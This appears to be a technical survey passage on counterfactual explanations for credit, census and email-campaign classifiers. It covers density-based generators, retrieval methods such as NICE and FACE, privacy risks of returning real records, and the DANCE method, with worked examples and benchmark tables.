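When several models are in use and their internals are hidden, DensityFlow trains its own classifier to imitate them only in the regions where its counterfactuals fall. In tests, its counterfactuals stayed valid across models more often than those of competing methods. DensityFlow also queried the models far less often than methods that check every candidate against all of them.

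### Where the learned region is wrong

All these methods use a region learned from records in place of the real limits on applicants, so they can exclude applicants who are rare but possible. Someone who gets a raise of £800 and declines a higher credit limit would match the lender's closest counterfactual exactly, and the model would approve her. A density threshold would exclude this option because nobody in the records has taken it. Tan and colleagues note that a stricter threshold can mean larger changes for the applicant or leave no counterfactual within reach.

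Joshi and colleagues see an advantage in not telling a client to raise her income sharply if similar clients seldom manage it. But the few who could manage it would not get that advice either. If past applicants from some group seldom earned much, a method that has learned this pattern will recommend other changes to new applicants from that group.

The autoencoder may also reproduce a rare factual poorly, so that the decoded record differs from the applicant's before the search has changed anything. Results from REVISE on a public data set of credit card defaults suggest that such errors can be large. When Joshi and colleagues raised the weight λ from 0.00001 to 10 for a linear model, the average change in the code grew about 70-fold, but the average distance between factual and counterfactual stayed between 3,607.4 and 3,607.9. Most of this distance therefore probably came from faulty reconstruction.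 REVISE also changed a median of nine features, compared with two for Actionable Recourse.

C-CHVAE can also fail when the codes form separate clusters. It stops searching when its codes leave the range between the lowest and highest codes in the training data, but the space between clusters is within that range even though no applicants are there. Training an autoencoder pushes the codes towards a smooth distribution, which makes gaps smaller but doesn't rule them out.

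Even a code from a well-populated region can decode into an impossible record. Joshi and colleagues give this example of a client whom a model expected to default:

| | Factual | REVISE, neural network | Actionable Recourse, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bill in six months | 2,240 | 1,548.96 | 2,240 |
| Most recent bill | 2,050 | 2,059.79 | 2,050 |
| Highest payment in six months | 110 | 17.10 | 110 |
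| Most recent payment | 80 | 0 | 6,010 |
| Months of high spending, of six | 6 | 1.91 | 6 |

In REVISE's counterfactual, the most recent bill is higher than the highest bill. Actionable Recourse's counterfactual has the same kind of error in payments, by a much larger amount. Joshi and colleagues point out REVISE's contradiction and suggest searching over the features directly, with explicit rules and a penalty for leaving the data manifold.

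The contradiction can arise because this type of decoder uses the code to produce each feature separately. Only the code links the two bills, so small errors in each can reverse their order. The fraction of a month appears because the researchers set up the autoencoder to treat counts of months as positive real numbers.

Categories such as marital status are harder still. A model usually receives them as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. A gradual move from single to married passes through a row with 0.5 in both columns, which no real person could have. *TABCF* (2024) and *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) use the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to picking one category at random. A temperature setting controls how close it comes to a definite choice. Higher temperatures make the search easier, but it then works with mixtures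 of categories.

*Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the model instead of the search, training it to produce more plausible counterfactuals. This reduced a measure of implausibility by around 10% on Give Me Some Credit but did not change it significantly on the Adult census data. The paper suggests this is because Adult's many categorical features made it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training.

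### FCx and other recent generators

Some recent methods combine a learned data region with explicit rules. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, September 2026) trains a variational autoencoder to output counterfactuals directly. The seven terms of its training loss penalise an irregular latent space, distance from the factual, a wrong output from the model, violations of expert rules, departures from a causal graph estimated from the data, the number of changed features, and latent codes in sparse regions.

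The tests used two sets of US census records (Adult and KDD Census-Income), the newer census-based Folktables, and law school records, but no credit data. For the census data, the main rule was that age must rise if education rises and must not fall otherwise. The table gives results for the versions of FCx and of Mahajan and colleagues' method that were trained on this rule. A local outlier factor near 1 means the data around a counterfactual are about as dense as the data around its neighbours.

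| | Adult: valid | Adult: outlier factor | Adult: obey the rule | Folktables: valid | Folktables: outlier factor | Folktables: obey the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 54% | 1.05 | 6% | 100% | 1.00 | 40% |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 16.14 | 49% | 100% | 1.00 | 28% |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 100% | 1.64 | 70% | 100% | 1.00 | 68% |
| FCx | 100% | 1.23 | 83% | 100% | 1.09 | 84% |

Counterfactuals can lie close to the data and still break rules. On Adult, none of REVISE's counterfactuals counted as an outlier, yet only 7% obeyed even the simpler rule that age must not fall. If ages had risen and fallen equally often, at least half would have obeyed it, so something in the data or the set-up probably pushed ages down. C-CHVAE's high outlier factor on Adult confirms that searching among codes does not always keep counterfactuals close to the data.

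FCx's counterfactuals followed the rule most often, but the comparison favours FCx and the method of Mahajan and colleagues because only those two were trained on the rule. Markou and colleagues describe their approach as guaranteeing feasibility, yet 17% of its counterfactuals on Adult broke the rule. Unlike the solver of Asael and colleagues, a penalty in the training loss makes violations less common but can't exclude them.

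The other parts of the loss helped too. On Folktables, a version without the causal graph obeyed the rule in 71% of cases, and also removing the penalty for sparse regions lowered this to 65%. That penalty slowed training, especially on Adult, where adding it to the version without the graph raised the time for one pass through the data from about 3 to 43 seconds.

The density-based search by Wielopolski's group tends to settle on a single counterfactual, whereas *CounterFlowNet* (2026) generates several for the user to choose from. It changes features one after another and learns to produce each possible result with a probability proportional to its quality. The user decides how much validity, sparsity, proximity and plausibility contribute to that quality.

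In *FlowCF*, Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026) try to make learned counterfactuals sparser. They pair each refused record with its ten nearest accepted records and train a network to move from the refused record to an accepted one. For categorical features, the network predicts the final value directly instead of moving through mixtures of categories. A second network then selects which changes to keep, and every other feature keeps exactly its original value.

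FlowCF was tested on six data sets, including credit card defaults and Lending Club loans, with 1,000 refused cases from each. It changed 29% of the numerical features, compared with 89% for the best competing method, and its changes were 70% smaller. On other measures it was comparable to its competitors.

Making counterfactuals sparser can bring back the unusual combinations of values that learning from the data was meant to prevent. FlowCF's second network is trained to produce valid counterfactuals that change few features by small amounts, but its training does not penalise unusual combinations. In the lender's example, the first network would raise income and credit limit together. The second could then cancel the change to the credit limit, and further training could lead it to raise income alone to £3,300, the closest counterfactual in the empty part of the chart.

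## Retrieval: answering with a real past case

A generator trained on credit records can still produce a client whose latest bill is higher than her highest one. A bank can avoid this by showing a refused applicant the record of a past applicant whom its model accepts. If the record is accurate, its combination of features has occurred at least once.

The usual choice is the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the case most similar to the factual among the recorded cases with a different output. The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by looking up similar old ones. Warren, Smyth and Keane point out in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand* that researchers in that field considered using such neighbours as explanations well before the recent work on counterfactuals.

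### Finding the neighbour in a small table

Goethals (2024), in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, gives an example with ten past applicants. Lisa is a 21-year-old single woman in Brussels who earns $50,000, and the model refuses her credit.

To find her nearest unlike neighbour, we need a distance that handles both numbers and categories. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) adds up one term per feature. A categorical feature adds 0 if the two records agree and 1 if they don't. A numerical feature adds the difference between the two values divided by the feature's range in the records, which here is 47 years for age and $70,000 for salary.

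| Applicant | Age | Sex | City | Salary | Status | Model | Distance from Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona | 24 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Accepts | 1.21 |
| Ingrid | 26 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Refuses | 1.25 |
| Jade | 50 | F | Brussels | $100,000 | Married | Accepts | 2.33 |
| Gina | 27 | F | Antwerp | $80,000 | Married | Accepts | 2.56 |
| Edward | 70 | M | Brussels | $90,000 | Single | Accepts | 2.61 |
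| Derek | 47 | M | Antwerp | $100,000 | Married | Accepts | 4.27 |

The model rejects the other four applicants, so Fiona is Lisa's nearest unlike neighbour. The bank tells Lisa that she would have got the credit if she were 24, lived in Antwerp and earned $60,000.

Fiona's record shows that such a person can exist, but not that a given applicant can become like her. Fiona is also Ingrid's nearest unlike neighbour, and the two differ only in age. Ingrid's explanation therefore changes just one feature, the fewest possible, but she can't act on it because she would have to be two years younger.

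Even the guarantee that a retrieved case is real depends on its record being correct. If a clerk had entered a 42-year-old woman's age as 24, the bank would be using someone who never existed as an example. Retrieval passes such errors on unchanged and can repeat the same one to every applicant who resembles the faulty record.

### How rarely the records hold a close pair

Lisa's explanation changes three features. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) call a counterfactual good only if it changes one or two. They base this limit on studies showing that people learn unfamiliar categories more easily when examples differ in a single feature. The limit is an untested working definition, and Warren and colleagues cite later user studies in which people preferred two or three differences.

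Keane and Smyth took 20 public data sets, paired cases that had different outcomes and counted the features on which each pair differed.

| Data set | Cases | Features | Differ in 1 | Differ in 2 | Differ in 3 | Differ in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 9,291 | 7 | 0% | 1.5% | 23% | 3% |
| Votes | 435 | 17 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 0% | 0.3% | 8.8% | 91% |
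| Yeast | 1,484 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Liver | 345 | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| German credit | 914 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 17 of the 20 data sets, the share of pairs with one or two differences rounds to zero.

These shares understate how often retrieval can work. A refused applicant needs only one good partner among thousands of records, so a tiny share of pairs can serve many people. The count also treats salaries of $60,000 and $60,001 as different. When Keane and Smyth ignored differences within a small tolerance, just over 20% of the abalone cases had a good counterfactual, although the share of pairs was close to zero. Only 4% of the liver cases had one.

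Warren and colleagues counted only counterfactuals that change at least one category, because people in an earlier user test had learned more from categories than from numbers. In the data on contraceptive choice, they found 1,050 such counterfactuals with two differences among 1,425 cases. In the data on German credit, thyroid disease and two other data sets, they found none with one or two differences.

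### Adapting a known pair to a new case

Since good pairs are rare, Keane and Smyth reuse the ones that exist. Their example is an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The records include an 80 kg man who drank six units in one hour on an empty stomach and was over the limit. Another man differed only in taking an hour and a half to drink them, and he was under the limit.

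Suppose a 90 kg man has drunk seven units in one hour on an empty stomach, and the model puts him over the limit. The method looks for the good pair whose first member most resembles him, and finds the pair above. Its two members differ only in drinking time, so the method copies the hour and a half into his record, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model. If the model still puts him over the limit, the method tries the drinking times of other people who were under it, starting with those most similar to him, until the output changes or no one is left.

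In tests on five data sets, about 11% of cases had a good counterfactual in the records, with a tolerance of 1–2%. Copying from the nearest pair raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual to just over 40%, and trying further values raised it to just under 94%. On a data set of 6,400 wines, 559 known pairs were enough to raise the share from 6% to almost 90%.

The new counterfactuals were on average 10–20% farther from the case than those already in the records. When the method kept the closer result whenever both steps produced one, the new counterfactuals were nearer than the recorded ones on all five data sets. The comparison is loose because the recorded distances come only from cases that had a good partner. Keane and Smyth did not test the results on people, though the later Alien Zoo experiment gave players training cases as explanations.

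The adapted record is no longer a real one. Each value comes from someone's record, but nobody need have had them together.

### NICE: copying one value at a time

NICE, short for Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations, also mixes two records, but it takes the values from the factual's own nearest unlike neighbour.

1. Find the nearest recorded case that gets the other output from the model, counting only cases that the model classifies correctly.
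2. List the features on which the factual and this neighbour differ.
3. For each listed feature, make a version of the factual with the neighbour's value, and score it.
4. Keep the version with the best score. If the model's output has changed, stop. Otherwise, take that feature off the list and repeat step 3 from the new version.

The search can't fail as long as the records contain a suitable neighbour, because copying all the neighbour's values reproduces the neighbour, which is valid.

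Goethals does not specify a model for the ten applicants, but all the predictions fit an invented rule that accepts anyone who earns at least $50,000 plus $400 for each year of age. Under this rule, Lisa needs $58,400. Copying Fiona's age into Lisa's record raises the salary Lisa needs, and copying Fiona's city changes nothing. Copying Fiona's salary of $60,000 gets Lisa accepted, so NICE stops there. The distance between Lisa's record and the counterfactual falls from 1.21 to 0.14, and Lisa no longer has to move to Antwerp.

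NICE has three ways to score a version:

$$R_{\text{sparsity}}=g\qquad R_{\text{proximity}}=\frac{g}{\Delta d}\qquad R_{\text{plausibility}}=g\,(e_{\text{before}}-e_{\text{after}})$$

Here *g* is how far the copied value moves the model's score towards the other output, and Δ*d* is the distance it adds. The error *e* measures how badly an autoencoder trained on the records reproduces the version. A large error suggests that the version is unlike those records.

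### How copying brings back impossible mixtures

Combining values from two possible records can produce an impossible one. In the Connect Four example with 14 discs, a rule-checked search found a valid board with c2 changed from yellow to red and a1 from red to yellow. If NICE uses this board as the neighbour, copying c2 alone raises the score from −1 to 15, above the threshold of 9, so NICE stops. The resulting board has eight red discs and six yellow ones, which cannot occur with red to move.

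The plausibility score is meant to prevent such mixtures. In the invented lender's records, credit limits stay within £200 of monthly income. Suppose the refused applicant's nearest accepted neighbour has an income of £3,300 and a limit of £3,100. An autoencoder that has learned how limits relate to income will reproduce a record less accurately as the gap between its income and limit widens, so we can use the gap as a proxy for the autoencoder's error.

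| First value copied | Income | Credit limit | Gain in score | Rise in error | Sparsity reward | Plausibility reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £3,300 | £2,500 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 | −1,280,000 |
| Credit limit | £2,500 | £3,100 | 600 | 600 | 600 | −360,000 |

The sparsity version copies the income, which reaches the threshold of £9,100, and stops there. This is the closest counterfactual, but it lies in the empty part of the chart. The plausibility version first copies the credit limit, because the reward for doing so is less negative. This raises the score only to £8,100, so it has to copy the income too and ends at the neighbour's real record.

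NICE reached this result partly by luck. Brughmans and colleagues expect most mixtures to have a larger error than either real record, so negative rewards will be common. When rewards are negative, the formula favours changes that achieve little. It even gives a positive reward to a change that moves the score the wrong way and raises the error, because two negatives multiply to a positive. NICE can also still return an impossible mixture, because the autoencoder only ranks the ones available.

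In an example from the Adult census data, the model predicts that a divorced 52-year-old saleswoman who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains earns less than $50,000. The retrieved neighbour has capital gains of $5,178, is 54 and works 50 hours. The sparsity and proximity versions copy only the capital gains, while the plausibility version also copies the age.

The printed example also probably contains a mistake. Both women have a bachelor's degree and an education code of 9, but in the Adult data 9 means a high-school diploma and 13 means a bachelor's degree. NICE doesn't check for this mismatch because it changes only features on which the two records differ.

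### How NICE compares with other methods

Brughmans and colleagues tested ten methods on 40 data sets, with a neural network and a random forest for each, and asked for 160,000 explanations in all. The table gives each method's average rank among the ten for the neural networks, where 1 is best. The last column shows how often a counterfactual was also valid for the random forest.

| Method | Cases answered | Average time | Sparsity rank | Proximity rank | Plausibility rank | Valid for the other model |
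|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour unchanged | 100% | 0.004 s | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 94.3% |
| NICE, sparsity | 100% | 0.015 s | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 68.3% |
| NICE, proximity | 100% | 0.020 s | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 68.7% |
| NICE, plausibility | 100% | 0.081 s | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 81.3% |
| Keane and Smyth | 62.7% | 0.026 s | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 | 43.4% |
| DiCE | 70.1% | 131 s | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 | 54.9% |

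Copying only some of the neighbour's values brings the counterfactual much closer to the original input but makes it less plausible and less likely to remain valid if the model changes. The unchanged neighbour also came first or tied for first on four other measures of plausibility. Some of those measure how close a counterfactual is to recorded cases, so the neighbour is almost certain to score well on them because it is a recorded case itself.

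The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage in two ways. A method that finds no counterfactual for a case gets the worst rank for that case, so the plausibility ranks partly reflect how many cases each method answered. The researchers also withheld the model's internals from every method, and DiCE would have run faster with access to them. With random forests, 76.0% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid for the other model, a higher share than for any of the three copying versions of NICE.

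Keane and Smyth's method answered 94% of cases in their own tests but far fewer in the tests by Brughmans and colleagues, who had to write their own version of it. Many of the 40 data sets in the later tests also have more features than those Keane and Smyth used.

### FACE: a route through real cases

NICE does not account for what lies between the factual and the neighbour. FACE, by Poyiadzi and colleagues, returns an unchanged recorded case, but chooses it by the path that leads to it from the factual.

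The method first turns the records into a graph. Each record is a point, and an edge joins two records if they are at most ε apart and the step between them is permitted. A bank could forbid steps that lower someone's age, for example, and an applicant could forbid steps that require a divorce. The cost of an edge is

$$w_{ij}=-\log\hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\cdot\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

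where *p̂* is the estimated density halfway between the two records, on a scale from 0 to 1. A step through an empty region therefore costs more than an equally long step through a crowded one. The possible targets are records in dense enough regions that the model accepts with high confidence, at least 75% in the published tests. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the target with the cheapest route.

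In this invented example, six people have the following training and salaries. The model accepts those who earn at least £40,000, and A is the refused applicant.

| Person | Years of training | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | £20,000 |
| B | 1 | £20,000 |
| C | 2 | £20,000 |
| D | 2 | £30,000 |
| E | 2 | £40,000 |
| F | 0 | £40,000 |

Let one year of training and £10,000 of salary each count as a distance of 1. F is then the nearest unlike neighbour, at a distance of 2 from A, while E is 2.83 away. Suppose ε is 2 and the estimated density is 0.5 halfway between each person and the next from A to E. Halfway between A and F it is only 0.05, because hardly anyone untrained earns £30,000. Suppose also that skipping someone on the way to E gives no advantage.

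| Route | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A – F | 2 | 2 × 3.00 = 5.99 |
| A – B – C – D – E | 4 | 4 × 0.69 = 2.77 |

FACE returns E, although the route is twice as long. On that route, A would spend two years training before looking for better pay, which is sensible advice for the low-skilled mortgage applicant Poyiadzi and colleagues describe.

The route avoids the gap only while the estimated density there is low enough. If it rises above 0.25, the direct step has less weight than the route around the gap, and FACE returns F. A smoother density estimate could cause this by spreading some of the crowd's density into the gap. Setting ε below 2 removes the direct step, but setting it below 1 removes every edge, and A gets no answer.

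Poyiadzi and colleagues saw the same pattern on artificial data. With two neighbours per point and an ε of 0.25, FACE found no counterfactual. It found a good one with four neighbours and an ε of 0.35, and a bad one with ten neighbours and an ε of 0.80. They start with strict settings and loosen them until an answer appears, so the person adjusting the settings has to notice when to stop.

FACE measures density only at the midpoint of each step, so it can accept a long step that crosses an empty region on either side of a dense midpoint. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) samples the density at several points along each step. Its strict version requires every sampled point to be dense enough, while a more flexible version requires only a high enough average. Both versions build the route outwards from the factual towards a known counterfactual,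 without a graph of all the records. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) adds up the negative log-likelihood over every small segment of the route.

A graph of all the records can also be too large to fit in memory. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), one widely available version of FACE needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records. The 48,842 records of the Adult data would make about 2.4 billion pairs. The researchers therefore searched only a sample, which can leave out the best target or a record needed to complete a route.

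None of these refinements shows that anyone has travelled the route. A, B, C, D and E are different people, and the records may not follow any of them over time. This is why FACE could return a chess position that no legal moves lead to.

### When no suitable record exists

Retrieval can answer every applicant as long as the model accepts someone in the records and any record will do. It becomes harder when the applicant can't or won't change some features. Meel, Nomeir and colleagues (2025), in *What If, But Privately*, let her fix such features and search only among records that match hers on all of them:

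$$\theta^*=\arg\min_i\,d(x,y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\text{ and }x\text{ agreeing on every fixed feature}$$

If Lisa fixes her sex and city, the only accepted record left is Jade's, and Jade is 50 and earns twice as much. If Lisa also fixes her marital status, no record is left. She can avoid this problem by copying single values, such as Fiona's salary without her address, but the resulting combination may never have occurred. A bank with more records has a better chance of finding a match, though each additional fixed feature reduces that chance.

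### What a returned record reveals about someone else

Lisa's explanation contains Fiona's whole record except her name. If Lisa has a public list such as a voter register, she can look for a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp. If she also knows who is in the data set, as Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) assume, she can identify Fiona as the only person in it who fits, and so learn her salary and marital status. Their paper, *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, introduced this as the explanation linkage attack.

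Their remedy is to blur the features that an outsider could look up, here age, sex and city, until at least *k* people in the records match. Suppose the bank describes the counterfactual as a single woman aged 24 to 27 in Antwerp who earns $60,000. Fiona, Gina and Ingrid all match on age, sex and city. This protection is weak, since two of the three are single and earn $60,000.

Blurring can also make the explanation wrong. At that salary, the model accepts applicants aged 24 or 25 and rejects those aged 26 or 27, so only half of the combinations described are valid. Goethals calls the share of valid combinations the explanation's pureness. Her algorithm repeatedly widens the description to include another accepted record nearby, then tries small changes that improve its quality while keeping *k* people in it.

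She compared this with blurring the whole data set in advance so that each description fit at least ten people. Information loss is roughly how much of each blurred feature's range the description covers.

| Data set | People with a unique combination | Information loss: explanation only | Information loss: whole data set | Pureness: explanation only | Pureness: whole data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
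| Adult | 3.2% | 0.6% | 16.0% | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| Hospital | 6.3% | 3.4% | 26.0% | 91.4% | 63.8% |
| German credit | 83.7% | 21.4% | 59.6% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Informs | 76.2% | 10.0% | 36.3% | 85.3% | 72.4% |

Blurring only the explanation did better on all four, because the bank doesn't have to blur records it never shows anyone. The losses were larger where more people had a unique combination. They also tended to be larger for minority groups, who have fewer similar people to hide among, so they may get vaguer or less reliable explanations.

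NICE usually reveals less because it copies only some of the neighbour's values, so Lisa would learn only that an accepted applicant earned $60,000. But when NICE has to copy every value, it returns the neighbour's full record.

An outsider may also want to know whether a particular person is in the training data, which could reveal that she once applied for credit. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* that a collection of released counterfactuals can be enough to work this out, without access to the model. They borrow attacks designed for synthetic data, one of which compares how densely the released records cluster around the person with how densely an independent sample does. A high ratio suggests that she was in the training data. They study NICE, DiCE and a variant of DiCE that returns training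 records unchanged. A bank therefore can't rely on limiting the number of questions per customer, because an attacker can pool the answers that many customers received.

*Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) proposes differential privacy against membership attacks. Differential privacy adds enough randomness that the result hardly depends on whether any one person's record was in the data. This guarantee conflicts with retrieval, which returns one person's exact record.

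### Hiding the applicant from the bank

The applicant may also want to keep her finances private from the bank until she has a good chance of acceptance, or she may have only a few attempts. Meel and colleagues' method lets her find the nearest accepted record without revealing her own.

Their simplest scheme uses two servers that hold the same records and do not communicate with each other. The applicant adds a secret random vector *Z*, multiplied by a different known number α for each server, to her features *x*. Each server computes the squared distance from this disguised input to every record *y*:

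$$\lVert y-(x+\alpha Z)\rVert^2=\lVert y-x\rVert^2-2\alpha\,(y-x)^{\top}Z+\alpha^2\lVert Z\rVert^2$$

She knows the last term and subtracts it. The two answers then give her two equations with two unknowns, one of which is her true distance.

Suppose her only feature is 3, a record has 5 and *Z* is 2. With α equal to 1 and 2, the servers receive 5 and 7 and return 0 and 4. She subtracts 4 and 16, which leaves −4 and −12. The squared distance plus the middle term is −4, and the squared distance plus twice the middle term is −12, so the middle term is −8 and the squared distance is 4, which is correct. The real scheme does this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so each disguised input is equally likely whatever her features are. The servers also add shared noise to the middle term, which cancels out of the distance. Once she knows which record is nearest, she fetches it with another protocol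 that hides her choice.

If the servers collude, they can subtract one disguised input from the other and recover Lisa's features. The scheme also gives Lisa her distance from every record in the database, which reveals more about past applicants than she needs. Meel and colleagues reduce this leak with a version that reveals only the differences between distances. This does little to protect Fiona, because Lisa still receives Fiona's full record.

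## Email campaigns: constraints written by experts or learned from data

Copying single values between records can produce combinations that nobody has seen before. The records don't show which of these are merely rare and which are wrong, but people who work in the field often know. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026) present DANCE, a method that can use this knowledge, in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*. They developed it with Freshmail, a company whose customers send marketing emails in batches of up to hundreds of thousands.

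If too many of these emails are poor, internet providers may blacklist Freshmail's servers. The company therefore wanted a model that recognises poor campaigns. It also wanted counterfactuals that show customers what to change, such as the sending hour or the subject line.

### Why limits on single features are not enough

Many counterfactual generators, including DiCE, let the user set a permitted range for each feature. In an email campaign, these ranges can keep the sending hour between 0 and 23, but marketers' rules mostly concern combinations of features. For example, an emoji in the subject line may suit a toy shop's customers but annoy business clients.

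DANCE stores links between features in a directed graph without cycles, and it supports two kinds of constraint. The first is a linear relation, where the weight on each arrow is how much one feature changes with another. For example, in a graph learned from wine data, more residual sugar goes with less alcohol, so a counterfactual that adds sugar should also lower the alcohol.

The second kind is a conditional probability. Each feature has a table of how likely its values are, given the values of the features that point to it. These tables can represent nonlinear relations. They can also rule out a combination by giving it a probability of zero, as in the paper's example of a pregnant man.

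Experts can supply the whole graph, part of it or none, and an algorithm learns the rest from data. The main algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, looks for a feature that is statistically independent of the errors made when predicting the other features from it. It puts this feature first in the causal order, removes its influence from the others and repeats the search. The resulting order is reliable only if the relations are linear, the noise doesn't follow a bell curve and there are no cycles. Bobek and colleagues can't assume that these conditions hold for every data set, so they call the learned relations plausibility constraints and make no causal claim. A counterfactual that satisfies these constraints may still be bad advice, such as telling the loan applicant to save more in order to raise her salary.

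### The loss and the search

DANCE looks for the candidate *x'* with the lowest total loss:

$$L=\max\Bigl(0,\;\max_{c\neq y'}P_c(x')-P_{y'}(x')\Bigr)+\lambda\bigl(\omega_1L_{\text{div}}+\omega_2L_{\text{prox}}+\omega_3L_{\text{spars}}+\omega_4L_{\text{plaus}}\bigr)$$

*P* is the model's probability for a class. The first term is zero once the desired class *y'* is at least as probable as every other class. The numbers λ and ω weight the other four terms, three of which are

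$$L_{\text{prox}}=1-\cos(x,x')\qquad L_{\text{spars}}=\frac{\text{features changed}}{M}\qquad L_{\text{div}}=1-\det K$$

where *M* is the number of features. The proximity term uses a weighted cosine, which compares the proportions between features and ignores their overall size. If every value in a record doubles, its distance from the original is still zero.

The diversity term applies when the user wants several counterfactuals. Each entry of the matrix *K* is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance between two of them. Two identical counterfactuals give a determinant of 0 and the full penalty of 1. Two counterfactuals at a distance of 1 give a determinant of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and a penalty of 0.25.

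For linear relations, the plausibility term compares each feature with the value that its parents in the graph predict:

$$L_{\text{plaus}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\Bigl(x'_i-\sum_{p\,\to\,i}w_{p\to i}\,x'_p\Bigr)^2$$

For probability tables, the term is the average, over the features, of −log *P* for each feature given its parents. Like the causal distance of Mahajan and colleagues, the linear version has no term specific to the individual, so an unusual record gets a penalty even before any of its features change.

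Because DANCE counts changed features, it can't use gradient-based methods, so it searches with a tree-structured Parzen estimator. The search starts from recorded cases and samples drawn from the graph. It then divides the candidates tried so far into a better and a worse group, estimates which values are common in each, and proposes new candidates with values that are common in the better group and rare in the worse. This requires only the model's outputs. DANCE finds one counterfactual at a time, and the diversity term pushes each new one away from those already found.

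### The benchmark on 140 data sets

Bobek and colleagues compared DANCE with seven other methods on 140 data sets from OpenML, a public repository. Every method had to produce three counterfactuals per case for the same model, an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the features. Writing expert rules for so many data sets was impractical, so the researchers used DirectLiNGAM to learn all the graphs. All weights ω were 1. The table gives average ranks among the eight methods, where 1 is best.

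| Measure | DANCE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 2.86 | DiCE, 3.54 |
| Model's probability for the desired class | 1.75 | DiCE, 3.87 |
| Proximity | 2.55 | CFNOW, 3.29 |
| Sparsity | 2.03 | DiCE, 3.21 |
| Plausibility | 2.54 | LUX, 3.55 |
| Diversity | 4.34 | Wachter and colleagues, 2.96 |
| Search time | 2.37 | LUX, 3.14 |

Bobek and colleagues report that DANCE's lead is statistically significant for probability, sparsity and plausibility. It ranked fourth in diversity, behind Wachter and colleagues' method, DiCE and LORE. Of those three, only DiCE aims for diversity, and the other two gave different answers by chance over three runs. The search times exclude the time needed to learn the graph.

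The plausibility result is weaker than it looks because the benchmark measured plausibility with the same formula that DANCE minimises. LUX ranked lower even though, according to the paper, it returns only recorded cases. Real records scatter around a fitted line, while DANCE can put its counterfactuals right on it. Scoring better than real data therefore shows that DANCE's counterfactuals agree with the learned graph, not that they are realistic.

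The researchers also ran DANCE without the plausibility term. Adding the term improved the plausibility measure by about 20% and left validity unchanged, but it lowered the model's probability for the desired class by 10%. It also made the counterfactuals less sparse and less diverse, since a change to one feature required changes to the features linked to it.

### What DANCE suggested for real campaigns

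For the industrial study, Bobek and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the more than one million campaigns that Freshmail's customers sent between 2019 and 2021. They labelled each campaign as bad or acceptable based on its open, click, spam complaint and unsubscribe rates. Their model classified 67% of the test campaigns correctly.

Marketing experts helped draw the graph, which links the sending hour and the style of the subject line to the type of audience and the subject of the campaign. Most of their rules concern what works, such as sending early to business clients or avoiding too many emotional triggers. The customer could easily send a campaign that breaks these rules, though the experts advise against it.

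DANCE could change only what recipients see before they open an email. It found at least one valid counterfactual for 3,248 (65%) of the 5,000 campaigns that the model had classified as bad. Of its counterfactuals, 4,351 changed one feature, 732 changed two and 107 changed more. They changed the sending hour 4,455 times, far more often than any other feature. For one cosmetics campaign, a counterfactual removed the percentage and the emoji from the subject line and moved the sending time from 11 a.m. to 8 a.m. A marketing expert found this sensible because these recipients tend to read such offers when they first check their mail.

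The 65% is the share of campaigns for which the model's output changed. The study reports no results from sending the altered campaigns, and the model, which misclassifies a third of campaigns, may be wrong about many of the altered ones. Campaigns sent at 8 may also have done better because more careful marketers sent them. Bobek and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,752 failures came from the experts' rules, the fixed features or the search itself.

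The researchers found that the suggested sending hours differed significantly between business and consumer audiences, and took this as a sign that DANCE respected the rules. But the hours may have differed in the original campaigns too, or the model may have learned the difference without any rules. Running DANCE without the experts' graph could have tested whether the rules caused the difference.

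### A penalty can lose to the other terms

DANCE rejects candidates that break a hard constraint, such as a fixed feature, but only penalises softer departures from the graph. For example, suppose that emojis are forbidden in emails to business clients, and that the model rates a business campaign sent at 3 p.m. as bad. There are two valid counterfactuals, and each has a total equal to its distance plus the penalty weight for each rule it breaks.

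| Counterfactual | Distance | Rules broken | Total, weight 0.2 | Total, weight 0.5 | With a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an emoji | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Excluded |
| Send at 8 a.m. | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

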